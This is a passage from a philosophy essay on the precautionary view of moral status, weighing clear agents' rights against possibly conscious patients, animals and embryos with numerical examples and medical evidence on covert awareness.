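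None of these three philosophers argues that over-attribution is wrong in itself. Beyleveld and Pattinson's theory gives a reason to think it can be, since it may deprive Carl of something he had a right to, as with the single dose of medicine. But spending money on the patient wrongs Carl only if the patient isn't an agent, because an agent's life outranks his dental care. Agnes therefore risks wronging somebody whichever way she decides.

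Under the earlier policy of making as few mistakes as possible, she would favour Carl over any patient with a status below 0.5, as she would under the rights rule. This is the closest the argument from over-attribution comes to establishing the rule, but the policy doesn't cover a dolphin with a status of 0.6. The policy also treats letting somebody die and depriving somebody of dental care as equally serious wrongs, which is hard to reconcile with Gewirth's ranking of goods.

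### Small differences at the border

If officials adopted the rights rule, the line between clear and possible agents would matter far more than it does when they weigh the interests on each side. Beyleveld and Pattinson are unsure whether children in the early stages of communication behave like agents. Suppose such a child will die without an operation, and the money for it would otherwise pay for Carl's dental care. If an official judges that the child falls just short of being a clear agent, the rights rule requires her to spend the money on Carl. If she sees the child a month later, when it has learned a few more words, she may judge that it is now a clear agent and pay for the operation.

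An official who weighs the two claims would probably save the child both times. If the child's status was 0.95 at first, its claim to life was worth 95 then and is worth 100 a month later, while Carl's claim to dental care is worth 5 throughout.

A defender of the rights rule might answer that laws often draw sharp lines, such as a minimum voting age. However, someone who is a day too young to vote only has to wait for the next election, whereas the child could die. Under weighing, the smallest difference in status also decides who lives when both would otherwise die, but there the two losses are equal and something has to break the tie. The child's death would be a greater loss than Carl going without dental care.

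People also disagree about where the line between clear and possible agents is. Holm and Coggon argued that anyone as uncertain about other minds as Beyleveld and Pattinson should class many animals as clear agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson replied that the evidence about chimpanzees and dolphins is inconclusive. If officials weigh interests, this disagreement affects how much a chimpanzee's life counts. If they followed the rights rule, the chimpanzee's classification would determine whether its life came before Carl's dental care or yielded to his smallest generic interest. An official who was only 60 per cent sure that chimpanzees behave like agents would have to decide whether that was enough to class them as clear agents.

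### Small risks to a clear agent

Absolute priorities are difficult to apply when people are unsure what they are dealing with or what their actions will do. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates this with a skier who is about to cause several deaths. A bystander can save the victims only by killing the skier, but does not know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. Smith and Jackson assume that an absolutist would forbid killing a skier who endangered them unintentionally. Huemer, who reports the example, thinks that many absolutists would disagree, so he uses criminal trials instead. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, but no court can be completely certain that a defendant is guilty.

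The same difficulty arises if clear agents' lives have a fixed priority over those of possible agents. Suppose the unconscious patient will die unless an ambulance takes it to hospital, and the ambulance might kill a pedestrian on the way. Huemer identifies three ways to apply an absolute priority to such a risk.

**Any risk counts.** The ambulance must not set out, however unlikely an accident is, because the pedestrian's life has priority, even though the patient will certainly die without it. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that great art matters more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. There is always some chance that more art training will produce a masterpiece, so the donor must give everything to art. Similarly, a health service that gave clear agents this priority would spend nothing on possible agents as long as the money could slightly reduce any clear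 agent's risk of losing something they had a right to.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Peterson proposed a precautionary rule with a similar structure. It excludes every option that has any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. If a clear agent's death is bad enough, the rule excludes sending the ambulance. It probably also excludes keeping the ambulance at the station, because a clear agent nearby might have a heart attack.

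If the priority covered only certain harms, the ambulance could go, because an accident is not certain. But hardly any harm is completely certain, so the priority would almost never apply, and officials would still have to weigh rights against interests in nearly every case.

**Only risks above a threshold matter.** Suppose officials may risk a pedestrian's life only if the chance of killing someone is below 1 per cent. Two patients need separate journeys, and each journey carries a 0.9 per cent chance of a fatal accident, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Each journey is permissible when judged on its own, whether or not the other takes place. But the two together carry a chance of about 1.8 per cent, so officials may not make both.

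Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle: if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that someone could defuse by cutting either of two wires but would set off by cutting both. Cutting one wire changes what will happen if they cut the other. The first ambulance journey, however, doesn't make the second any more dangerous.

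The threshold could apply to the whole series of journeys instead of to each one. Huemer replies that almost any large system would then exceed it. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, the cumulative risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit. If each juror had to consider only their own past verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. Someone who had convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might now need to be 99 per cent sure of guilt, while a new juror needed to be only 95 per cent sure.

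In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the threshold by basing it on the claims of individuals. They argue that only individuals have rights, so the risks that the two journeys pose to different pedestrians cannot be added together to exceed the limit. If each pedestrian's risk is below 1 per cent, both journeys may go ahead, even if somebody will probably die eventually.

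Huemer considers a view like this and tests it with a soldier who can end a just war in one of three ways. Each would save many more lives than it took, and the permitted risk to any one innocent person is 10 per cent.

| Tactic | Risk to each person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent | 10.1 per cent | About 0.1 |
| Bomb 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent | 10 per cent | 50 |
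| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants | 10 per cent | 1,000,000 |

Only shooting the man exceeds the limit, so a soldier who had to choose between that and destroying a city would have to destroy the city. Defenders of the individual threshold could add that the number of likely victims also matters. They would then have to say how many victims justify slightly exceeding the limit, and their rule would begin to look like weighing.

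Huemer also points out that the original problem returns when several risks fall on the same person. This would happen often in a hospital. Suppose Carl is a nurse, the patient has an infection, and each shift at the bedside gives Carl a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. After ten shifts his total risk is just under 1 per cent, and an eleventh takes it to about 1.1 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, his employer could require ten shifts but not the eleventh, even though it is no more dangerous than the first. Carl could waive his right and work the eleventh shift, but if he refused, the patient's death would be given no weight against that right.

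In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends theories with moral constraints against the general charge that they cannot handle risk. He argues that the debate has failed to distinguish several types of theory, and proves formal results about which of them can give satisfactory answers. This work is relevant because a fixed priority can be consistent. Agnes could score each option separately for the expected loss to clear agents and to possible agents, and use the second score only to break ties on the first. She would never approve two journeys separately but forbid them together. However, she would forbid both if each slightly increased the expected loss to clear agents. A consistent priority can therefore still let a tiny risk to the pedestrian outweigh the patient's certain death.

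Agnes might avoid this by ignoring extremely small risks. Danaher discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Dan Moller, who would disregard infinitesimal chances of wrongdoing, as people do in other decisions. Danaher is not fully satisfied, because it is unclear how large a risk must be before it matters. The proposal is also awkward for followers of Beyleveld and Pattinson, whose argument for treating Brian as an agent requires Agnes to take seriously even the smallest avoidable risk of wronging an agent. If she may ignore tiny risks to the pedestrian, she needs a reason not to ignore the tiny chance that an embryo is an agent.

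Beyleveld and Pattinson's own theory would face Huemer's objection to counting any risk if it lacked their proviso about more important requirements of the PGC. But to let the ambulance go under that proviso, Agnes must count saving the patient as more important than removing a remote danger to a pedestrian. She can't do that if requirements protecting clear agents always outrank those protecting possible agents.

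Remote risks are a problem even for the bacteria rule. A technician who destroys a culture for fun could say that this slightly reduces his chance of an infection, and his health is a generic interest. If any such benefit is enough, however unlikely, almost no action is a mere whim and the exception protects almost nothing. Beyleveld and Pattinson can keep the exception only if they discount very unlikely benefits. This changes little for someone who washes her hands, because bacteria have such low status that even a small benefit to her health outweighs their lives.

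### A large but finite priority

Huemer recommends giving every reason a finite weight. If we have a reason of weight W when an action certainly has some feature, then we have a reason of weight p × W when it has that feature with probability p. Rights can still be so important that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. The small risk to the pedestrian counts for a little, and the patient's certain death counts according to the patient's status.

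Someone attracted to the rights rule could use this idea to give clear agents a very strong priority. Suppose Agnes multiplies everything a clear agent stands to lose by 100. Carl's claim to a small amount of income rises from 1 to 100, while a possible agent's claim to life is always worth less than 100. When the losses are certain, Carl therefore wins every conflict on the earlier list, as he would under the rights rule. But suppose saving a patient with a status of 0.10 adds only one chance in a million to Carl's risk of death. Carl's claim is then worth 100 × 100 × 0.000001, or 0.01, and the patient's is worth 0.10 × 100, or 10, so Agnes should save the patient.

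This version avoids the objection from small risks, but it needs a justification that Beyleveld and Pattinson's theory does not provide. Carl's interests count for more than the patient's only because the patient may not be an agent, and the patient's status of 0.10 already reflects that doubt. Multiplying Carl's side by 100 would count the doubt twice.

The border also remains a problem, because a child whose status rose only from 0.95 to 1 would become a clear agent and suddenly have its claims multiplied by 100. Agnes could prevent this jump by making the advantage of clear agents shrink gradually as a possible agent's status rises. For example, she could raise status to a high power, such as the fourth, before multiplying it by importance. A status of 0.95 would then count as about 0.81, and a status of 0.10 as only 0.0001. The child would keep its operation, and Carl's dental care would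 take priority over the unconscious patient. Officials would still weigh each case, and anyone who wanted a stronger priority for clear agents would have to argue for a steeper discount on doubtful status.

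## What the cases about scarce medical resources show

Holm and Coggon argue that granting possible agents a moral status is a token gesture, and they support this with medical examples in which a possible agent and a clear agent have competing claims. Their main example is a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who opens their eyes and sleeps and wakes in cycles but shows no sign of awareness. As Beyleveld and Pattinson quote them, they think a sound decision about resources is unlikely to "favour" this patient over someone "whose dialysis can not be funded" or who can't find an NHS dentist. If so, the patient gains nothing from having a moral status.

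In response to these verdicts, Beyleveld and Pattinson doubt that precaution clearly favours the clear agent in each example. They add that even if it did, a few such cases could not show that clear agents take priority in every conflict. This second point is logically correct, but it doesn't establish which of the verdicts are right.

### Three grounds for stopping treatment

The example comes from Beyleveld and Brownsword's 2001 book on human dignity. They list three grounds that might justify withdrawing treatment from a patient in a vegetative state:

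- While still a clear agent, the patient left an instruction such as a living will, and stopping treatment fulfils an obligation to the person who wrote it.
- People know that the patient, while a clear agent, had a preference for stopping, and doctors may act on it.
- The resources could protect the generic interests of other clear agents.

Beyleveld and Brownsword offered these as considerations to weigh but did not say how much each counts. The verdict about dialysis and dentistry is Holm and Coggon's own estimate of the result the third consideration would give.

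Only reallocating resources sets the patient against somebody else. A living will raises a different problem. A clear agent can waive the protection of her own life, and the will does this in advance. But doctors protect the patient now because she may still be an agent who cannot show it, and agents change their minds. If she has changed hers, she can't tell anyone. Doctors who follow the will might therefore end the life of somebody who now wants to live, but ignoring it would override the only decision that anyone knows she made. The will is probably the better guide as long as the only thing against it is the bare possibility that she has changed her mind.

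The list is already a partial answer to the token-gesture charge, because nobody would need a ground for stopping treatment if the patient had no status. Suppose she left no instructions, nobody knows what she would have wanted, and insurance pays for her care but can't be used for anyone else's. Someone who gives her no status may stop treatment whenever it is convenient, while Beyleveld and Pattinson would need a reason. Holm and Coggon could reply that their charge concerns conflicts with the rights of clear agents, where the patient's status may still never make a difference.

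### Dialysis and dentistry

Holm and Coggon mention dialysis and dentistry in the same sentence, but the two conflicts are quite different. If Carl has kidney failure and will die without dialysis, he and the patient both stand to lose their lives, so Carl comes first under both the product formula and the rights rule. Because the two rules agree here, the dialysis case can't show which of them the precautionary view contains.

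Even in dialysis cases, one patient may be more certain than the other to die without treatment. Suppose Carl already receives dialysis and wants extra sessions that would reduce his risk of dying this year by five percentage points. On the invented scale that gives a life a weight of 100, his claim is worth 5. The patient will certainly die without artificial nutrition and hydration, so their claim is worth 10 if their status is 0.10.

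The patient's life outweighs Carl's dental care, which has a weight of 5, if the patient's status is above 0.05. In Holm and Coggon's own example, the competing claim is weaker still, because the person competing for the money can't find a dentist to *register* with and may have nothing wrong with their teeth. They have lost quick access to treatment they might need later. If Carl has a one in ten chance of needing dental care worth 5 and going without it, his expected loss is 0.5.

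| What Carl needs | Weight of his expected loss | Rights rule | Weighing, if the patient's status is 0.10 | Weighing, if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis, without which he will die | 100 | Carl | Carl | Carl |
| Extra dialysis that lowers his risk of death by 5 points | 5 | Carl | Patient | Carl |
| Registration with a dentist | 0.5 | Carl | Patient | Patient |

So one patient has a stronger claim than one unregistered person unless the patient's status is below 0.005. To answer this, Holm and Coggon would have to argue that the status is lower than that, or that an unregistered person stands to lose far more. Neither claim follows from one party being a clear agent.

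Many people will still feel that a health service shouldn't let its dentistry collapse to keep unconscious patients alive. They may be thinking of everyone who needs a dentist, whereas the table compares the patient with only one of them.

### Where the money would go

When a hospital stops treating a patient, the money it saves has no fixed recipient. It returns to a budget, and an official could spend it on dialysis, dentistry or a new roof. It may also help many more people that way. Suppose a year's care for the patient costs as much as dialysis for three people or dental treatment for 400.

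This gives Holm and Coggon a better argument than their examples do. As long as the money for the patient's care could instead treat a clear agent who is dying without treatment, an official can see the two as competing, and the clear agent takes priority. Possible agents would then lose in practice, even though the theory gives clear agents no fixed priority.

The same argument would require closing every publicly funded dental surgery, since the money spent there could also save lives. But existing health systems do provide small benefits with resources that could save lives, as Alex Voorhoeve (2020) observes in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, a chapter on a Dutch proposal for setting health priorities. If a service pays for both dentistry and the patient's care and needs money for Carl's dialysis, the official has to decide which to cut. Compared one at a time, Carl's claim is worth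 100, the patient's 10 and each dental patient's 5, so dentistry should be cut first. The patient's claim therefore has to outweigh only the claims to the least important treatment the service provides, which is much easier than outweighing claims to the most important treatment it can't afford.

But cutting dentistry by the cost of the patient's care affects 400 people. If their claims add up without limit, they total 2,000, far more than the patient's 10 or even a clear agent's 100. A service that added claims this way would let enough dental treatments take priority over a conscious person's life, so the unconscious patient would lose even if they were clearly an agent.

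The opposite policy is never to add claims together, which Gewirth's reasoning about taxes for healthcare seems to support. On the same figures, the patient's claim would outweigh those of any number of dental patients. In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve points out that this policy would require an official to save one person from death rather than 10,000 people from paraplegia. Voorhoeve thinks it absurd to say that the NHS must do this.

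### Adding up some claims but not others

His own view lies between these policies. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two judgments that many people share: we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but we should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He explains both with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. In the version that *On Limited Aggregation* gives, it works as follows:

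1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each according to its strength.

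The fourth condition matters most, and Voorhoeve justifies it by developing an idea of the philosopher Frances Kamm's. If you could either avoid a sore throat or save a stranger's life, you would be allowed to care more about yourself than about the stranger, but not nearly enough to let the stranger die. You would have a duty to put up with the sore throat. The same is true of everyone else with a sore throat, so each of them, considered individually, must agree that the stranger comes first, however many of them there are.

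Losing an arm is different, because most people think you may keep your arm rather than save a stranger's life. The stranger may also prefer to live, so comparing people one at a time produces no agreement. Voorhoeve thinks it is then permissible to settle the matter by asking which choice does more good overall, taking into account how many people are on each side. Kamm is stricter, and has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia can't together outweigh one death.

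The Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care proposed a rule of this kind in 2006. It would have ended public funding for treating any condition, such as a fungal toenail infection, whose annual burden was less than a tenth of the burden of being dead. More serious burdens could be added together across patients. Voorhoeve calculates that the health service would have spent as much on sparing 600 people ten years of impotence as on saving one 20-year-old's life, and that curing 12 20-year-olds of paraplegia would have taken priority over saving that life. The government first rejected the plan, but a later coalition endorsed it in outline in 2012. Voorhoeve defends the plan's general form but rejects the threshold of one tenth.

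The public's support for such a rule is uncertain. In one survey that Voorhoeve reviews, 64 per cent of 532 respondents, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, said that no number of headaches could outweigh a young person's life but that enough cases of paraplegia could. However, these respondents had chosen to answer a survey about this issue. In a survey of 827 members of the general public, about a fifth gave a comparable pair of answers. That figure probably understates support, because the smallest harm in the survey was a paralysed foot.

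Voorhoeve's cases involve people whose moral status nobody doubts. To apply his principle to the unconscious patient, an official must decide whether to discount the patient's claim for doubt *before* or *after* asking which other claims are relevant to it. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest one competing with it. The loss of a limb, with a weight of 25, is then just relevant to a clear agent's life, while dental care, with a weight of 5, is not. If the official discounts first, the results are these:

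| Whose life is at stake | Strength of the claim to life | Dental patients needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear agent's | 100 | No number is enough |
| A possible agent's, with a status of 0.50 | 50 | No number is enough |
| A possible agent's, with a status of 0.20 | 20 | 5 |
| A possible agent's, with a status of 0.10 | 10 | 3 |
| A possible agent's, with a status of 0.02 | 2 | 1 |

If she discounts afterwards, she compares dental care with the full importance of a life and judges the dental care irrelevant, so she gives a patient with a status of 0.10 priority over all 400 dental patients.

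Voorhoeve's reasoning seems to favour discounting first. His test is what Carl could reasonably keep for himself, and Carl may surely keep more when the being who needs his help might not be an agent. Gewirth's duty to help is similarly limited, since it applies only when the helper would give up nothing comparable. A defender of discounting afterwards could reply that if the patient is an agent, each of the 400 has a duty to give way, however many of them there are. The reply has some force, but it leaves out the possibility that the patient is not an agent, in which case 400 people go without treatment for nothing.

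Discounting first gives Holm and Coggon much of the result they wanted in the dentist case. A patient with a status of 0.10 defeats one dental patient but loses to three, and real budgets rarely involve fewer than three. Dentistry is also more important than the figure of 5 suggests. Voorhoeve argues that a health service should treat conditions that are usually minor because a few people suffer badly from them. If one of the 400 would otherwise need a serious operation, a loss worth 25, that person's claim alone outweighs the patient's discounted claim of 10. But the clear agents win here because of how much they stand to lose and how many of them there are. A patient with a status of 0.50 would defeat all the ordinary dental claims together.

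Limited aggregation has a structural weakness that an official would need to watch for. Joe Horton argues that views of this kind face a "fatal dilemma." One side of the dilemma is that a losing group can become the winner after gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival gains. Suppose 60 unconscious patients, each with a claim of 20, compete with 1,000 dental patients, each with a claim of 5. Each dental claim is exactly a quarter as strong as a rival claim, so it counts, and the dental patients win by 5,000 to 1,200. Now one person with a claim of 30 joins the unconscious patients, and two people with claims of 40 join the dental patients. The original dental claims are less than a quarter of 30, so they no longer count, and the unconscious patients win by 1,230 to 80.

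A view that avoids this result faces the other side of the dilemma. Two groups that each lose to a rival group can win once the two are merged and their rivals are merged. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma is fatal. For a health service, the practical danger is that a decision about unconscious patients might depend on which other cases happened to be in the same funding round.

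Small claims can also matter as tie-breakers. In one of Kamm's cases, a rescuer can save either of two people, and saving the second would also cure somebody's sore throat. *How to count sore throats* defends flipping a coin. Choosing the second person because of the sore throat would deprive the first of a fair 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. No coin is needed between Carl and the unconscious patient, because Carl's status is already higher. A coin might be needed between two unconscious patients of equal status if treating one of them would leave enough money for somebody's dental care. But if each has a status of 0.10, each patient's 50 per cent chance of living is worth 5, the same as the dental care, so the argument for the coin is much weaker than it would be between two clear agents.

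### Evidence that some unresponsive patients are aware

Evidence about these patients could decide real cases, because so much depends on whether the patient's status is nearer to 0.02 or to 0.50. In 2006, three years before Holm and Coggon's paper, researchers reported that a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state had followed an instruction to imagine playing tennis. Her response on a brain scan looked like that of healthy volunteers. A later study of 54 patients included one who answered yes-or-no questions about their own life by imagining different activities. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 96 specialists about what to call this condition, and "covert awareness" was the only name they agreed on.

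The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six centres in several countries tested 353 adults with severe brain injuries. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days before or after this examination, they also gave the patient instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which detects electrical signals at the scalp. About a third of the patients had both fMRI and EEG.

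| Diagnosis at the bedside | Patients | Followed the instruction on MRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20 per cent) |
| Minimally conscious, without responding to commands | 101 | 32 (32 per cent) |
| Able to respond to commands | 112 | 43 (38 per cent) |

Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on a scan. People usually quote this figure as one in four, but it includes patients who already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the figure is one in five. Schnakers and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses in which it was 14 to 17 per cent for the vegetative state.

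The bottom row of the table covers patients whom staff had seen follow commands, yet more than 60 per cent of them showed no response on the scans. The tasks demand sustained attention and memory, and patients' alertness fluctuates, so a negative scan is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, mentions a patient who failed such a test, later recovered, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

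EEG tests for covert command-following can also give false positives. In the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published methods of EEG analysis on recordings of patients who had received no command, so every positive result was wrong. Seven methods classed at most about 7 per cent of patients as positive, but the other three classed 14, 22 and 23 per cent as positive. The method with the highest rate dates from 2011, and Bodien and colleagues cite it among those their centres had tried on healthy volunteers. After a statistical correction, it classed fewer than 1 per cent of new patients as positive and still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the methods from published descriptions,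 and a second attempt at rebuilding two of them gave quite different rates.

Errors of this kind can't account for all of Bodien and colleagues' results. Among the unresponsive patients who had only an MRI scan, 11 of 61 followed the instruction. But a little arithmetic shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose the tests detect 38 per cent of the patients who can follow commands, as they did among those who responded at the bedside, and wrongly class a fraction *f* of the others as positive. If 20 per cent of patients in a coma or vegetative state test positive, the share who can really follow commands is

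(0.20 − *f*) / (0.38 − *f*)

This comes to about 53 per cent if there are no false positives, 45 per cent if *f* is 0.05, 25 per cent if *f* is 0.14, and zero if *f* is 0.20. None of these estimates is reliable. The tests may work differently in patients who can't respond at the bedside. The patients were also a convenience sample, mostly people who had survived for months and had access to a research centre, and the rate of covert awareness ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another.

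### What covert awareness does to a patient's status

A patient who imagines a tennis match because someone asked them to seems to be doing something voluntarily for a reason, which is what Beyleveld and Pattinson mean by agency. If brain activity on a scan counts as behaviour, this patient behaves more like an agent than any dog or pig. A patient who also answers questions about their life might well be a clear agent. In that case, the patient's life would outrank Carl's dental care without any discount, and the conflict over dialysis would be between two clear agents with equal claims.

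It is hard to go that far with every patient who passes the test, because others can treat a being as an agent only if they can grant it rights that it can waive. According to Hawkins, communication by scan is often limited to yes or no, and patients tire quickly, so probably only a few could give informed consent to treatment. A patient who can imagine tennis on request but can't answer questions fits better with beings whose agency is uncertain, such as dolphins and very young children.

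Few hospitals can offer such a scan and most patients never have one, but the results should affect the status of those patients too. To imagine that an embryo is an agent, Agnes has to suppose that a soul is locked inside a body it can't use. To imagine that a patient in a vegetative state is an agent, she has to suppose that the injury has cut off the mind's control over the muscles. That is an ordinary medical hypothesis, and doctors have found patients for whom it seems to be true. By Beyleveld and Pattinson's own measure, which is how easily one can imagine that a being is an agent, the patient should rank well above the embryo.

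How far above is less clear, because they say that status is not an ordinary probability. Someone who treated it as one might start from Bodien and colleagues' figure of one in five and give an untested patient a status of about 0.20. Under the rule for adding claims in the table before last, that patient would lose to five dental patients instead of three. The cause of the injury would also matter. Among the unresponsive patients, 39 of 108 with traumatic brain injuries showed covert awareness, compared with 4 of 45 whose brains had lost oxygen, mostly through cardiac arrest. An official might therefore give quite different priority to two patients who behave identically, because one was in a car crash and the other had a cardiac arrest.

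Hawkins recommends a simpler policy, Matthew Braddock's "precautionary personhood". Under this policy, we assume that an unresponsive patient is conscious, because denying a conscious person their personhood would be worse than the opposite mistake. This is a reasonable guide to bedside care, since talking to patients and treating possible pain have few drawbacks, although strong painkillers can make a patient less alert. It is a poor guide to dividing a budget. If every unresponsive patient had the full status of a person, an official choosing between treating one of them and paying for Carl's dialysis might have to toss a coin.

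Awareness also affects whether treatment benefits the patient. In one study Hawkins cites, patients with covert awareness soon after an injury were over four times as likely as other unresponsive patients to be able, a year later, to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. This strengthens the case for keeping them alive. However, about 60 per cent of covertly aware patients do not recover even partial independence, and between 15 and 30 per cent never regain consciousness. Hawkins thinks an aware patient may suffer from pain, fear and having no means of distraction. So a scan showing awareness can make a patient's claims count for more and also make it less certain that the patient would choose to go on living.

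It can also cast doubt on whether a living will applies. Someone who asked doctors to let her die if she became permanently unconscious may not have meant the instruction to cover a state in which she could hear her family. If she can answer questions reliably, her doctors should ask her what she wants.

### Charlotte Wyatt and organs from the dead

Holm and Coggon make similar remarks about Charlotte Wyatt, a very premature baby with severe lung and brain damage. In 2004 the High Court in London ruled that doctors need not put her on a ventilator if her breathing failed, although her parents wanted them to. The court considered Charlotte's own interests, not who else could use the equipment.

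Her case therefore fits the debate badly, because the competing interests were both hers. Ventilation might have prolonged her life but added to her suffering. A baby's status, whatever it is, scales both interests equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare. If her status were 0.3, for example, each interest would count for three tenths of its full weight, and the comparison would be the same as for an adult. The only clear agents with a close personal stake in the outcome were her parents, who favored treatment.

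The case would become a conflict over resources if another patient needed the ventilator. In a unit for newborn babies, that patient would be another baby, who is not a clear agent either. The clear agent's priority would matter only if the hospital could transfer the equipment or the money to adults, and then the comparison would be the one between the unconscious patient and Carl.

Holm and Coggon's remarks about organs from the dead respond to Beyleveld and Brownsword's 2007 book on consent. Suppose Carl needs a kidney and a person who has just died left no instructions. It is hard to say what a corpse would lose if its kidney were taken, and even if a surviving spirit were an agent, nobody knows whether it would have any use for one. Practically any rule would favor Carl, who may die, including a rule that gives the dead no status.

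The conflict is harder to resolve if the dead person refused to donate while alive. A clear agent made that decision, and living people have an interest in knowing that others will respect such decisions. Whether the refusal should outweigh Carl's life depends on what one clear agent may demand of another, and has little to do with the status of corpses.

### "Always" or "usually"

The dentist case shows that the precautionary view does not imply that the rights of clear agents always override the interests of possible agents. On that view, one unregistered person's small loss does not outweigh a patient's life unless the patient's status is extremely low, and no rule removes the need to compare the two. The case also answers the charge that giving possible agents some status is a token gesture, since someone who gave the patient no status would decide it differently.

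Holm and Coggon's examples can't show that clear agents usually take priority either, because they are a handful of cases that two critics selected. The organ case is weak evidence about patients who are still alive, since the dead have almost nothing identifiable to lose. Budgets provide a better argument, because the money that would keep one patient alive can often pay to treat many clear agents or save one of them.

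How often this happens depends on the health service. Where people regularly die for lack of dialysis, almost any sum spent on an unconscious patient could instead save a clear agent's life, and an official who weighed each case would nearly always decide against the patient. Where the service already pays for every effective life-saving treatment, the money would otherwise go to people with lesser needs, and the result depends on the patient's status, the size of those needs and whether different people's needs can be added together. The same principle would favour clear agents in one country and quite often favour possible agents in another.

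## How the two rules treat animals and AI systems

Unlike the unconscious patient, chimpanzees and dogs have never clearly behaved as agents do, so their status depends on what they can do now. Beyleveld and Pattinson rank chimpanzees above dogs.

### Chimpanzees and dogs

Suppose the chimpanzee's status is 0.30 and the dog's is 0.04. These figures are invented, as before, and the weights are still 100 for a life, 5 for dental care and 1 for a small amount of income.

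| Conflict | Strength of the claims | Rights rule | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee's life against Carl's life | 30 against 100 | Carl | Carl |
| Dog's life against Carl's life | 4 against 100 | Carl | Carl |
| Chimpanzee's life against Carl's dental care | 30 against 5 | Carl | Chimpanzee |
| Dog's life against Carl's dental care | 4 against 5 | Carl | Carl |
| Dog's life against a little of Carl's income | 4 against 1 | Carl | Dog |

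The two rules agree when lives are at stake on both sides but differ over Carl's minor benefits. Whether the animal is a chimpanzee or a dog matters under weighing but not under the rights rule. Under weighing, the dog's interests lose to Carl's dental care only narrowly, and giving the dog a status of 0.06 would reverse the result.

In most conflicts between people and animals, no human life is at stake. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, points out that a farmer may legally kill the animals he breeds but can be punished for cruelty to them. This resembles the rights rule, under which the farmer's income comes before the animal's life because it is a generic interest, while his enjoyment of cruelty gets no such priority because it is a whim. An official who weighed the two sides would also consider how much income the farmer would lose. His whole livelihood might well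 outweigh a pig's life, but a slightly higher profit might not.

Mamak also discusses a worker at Cincinnati Zoo who killed a gorilla in 2016 to protect a three-year-old who had fallen into its enclosure. Some environmental ethicists were not certain he should have. The precautionary view complicates the case because the child may not be a clear agent either. Beyleveld and Pattinson are as unsure about children who are just learning to communicate as they are about non-human primates. The rights rule required the worker to shoot if this child was a clear agent, but otherwise it doesn't settle the matter.

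Weighing compares the gorilla's certain death if the worker fired with the child's risk of death if he didn't. If the child's status was 0.90 and the gorilla's was 0.30, the worker should have fired only if the child's risk of death was above one in three. Many people would want him to fire at a much lower risk. Weighing would support that if the gorilla's status was much lower. At 0.03, any risk above one in thirty would be enough.

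### The charge of bias towards humans

Holm and Coggon suspect that Beyleveld and Pattinson favour their own species, for three reasons. Followers of Gewirth usually call an agent "it", but sometimes write "he" or "she". They call the right to life the most fundamental right, although in a theory that allows for robots it ought to be called a right to existence. They also deny that many animals are clear agents, even animals that Holm and Coggon think are very similar to us in every relevant way "except human communication".

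Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that the passages with gendered pronouns are only about human beings, some of whom would be insulted to be called "it". A self-aware robot could easily think of its permanent shutdown as death. In the film *Short Circuit*, a robot announces its self-awareness by declaring that it is alive. A bias towards biological words would not be a bias towards humans, since humans are not the only living things.

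Beyleveld and Pattinson say that dogs and cats fall short of being clear agents because they don't seem to act voluntarily for purposes that they treat as reasons, not because they lack a human language. They accept that a theory like theirs can't favour humans over other beings that display the same properties. They rank chimpanzees above human embryos, which suggests that they mean this.

This clears them of favouring humans as such, but their test may still favour beings that can talk. A woman who hides food can explain why. A chimpanzee that hides food from a rival may have an equally good reason, but an observer has to infer it. Agnes must also be able to grant a clear agent rights that it can waive, and she would find it difficult to recognise a waiver from a being with which she shares few signals. Until recently, a test that favoured beings that can talk would have favoured humans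 almost exclusively, but now it would also favour chatbots.

### Robots that behave like agents

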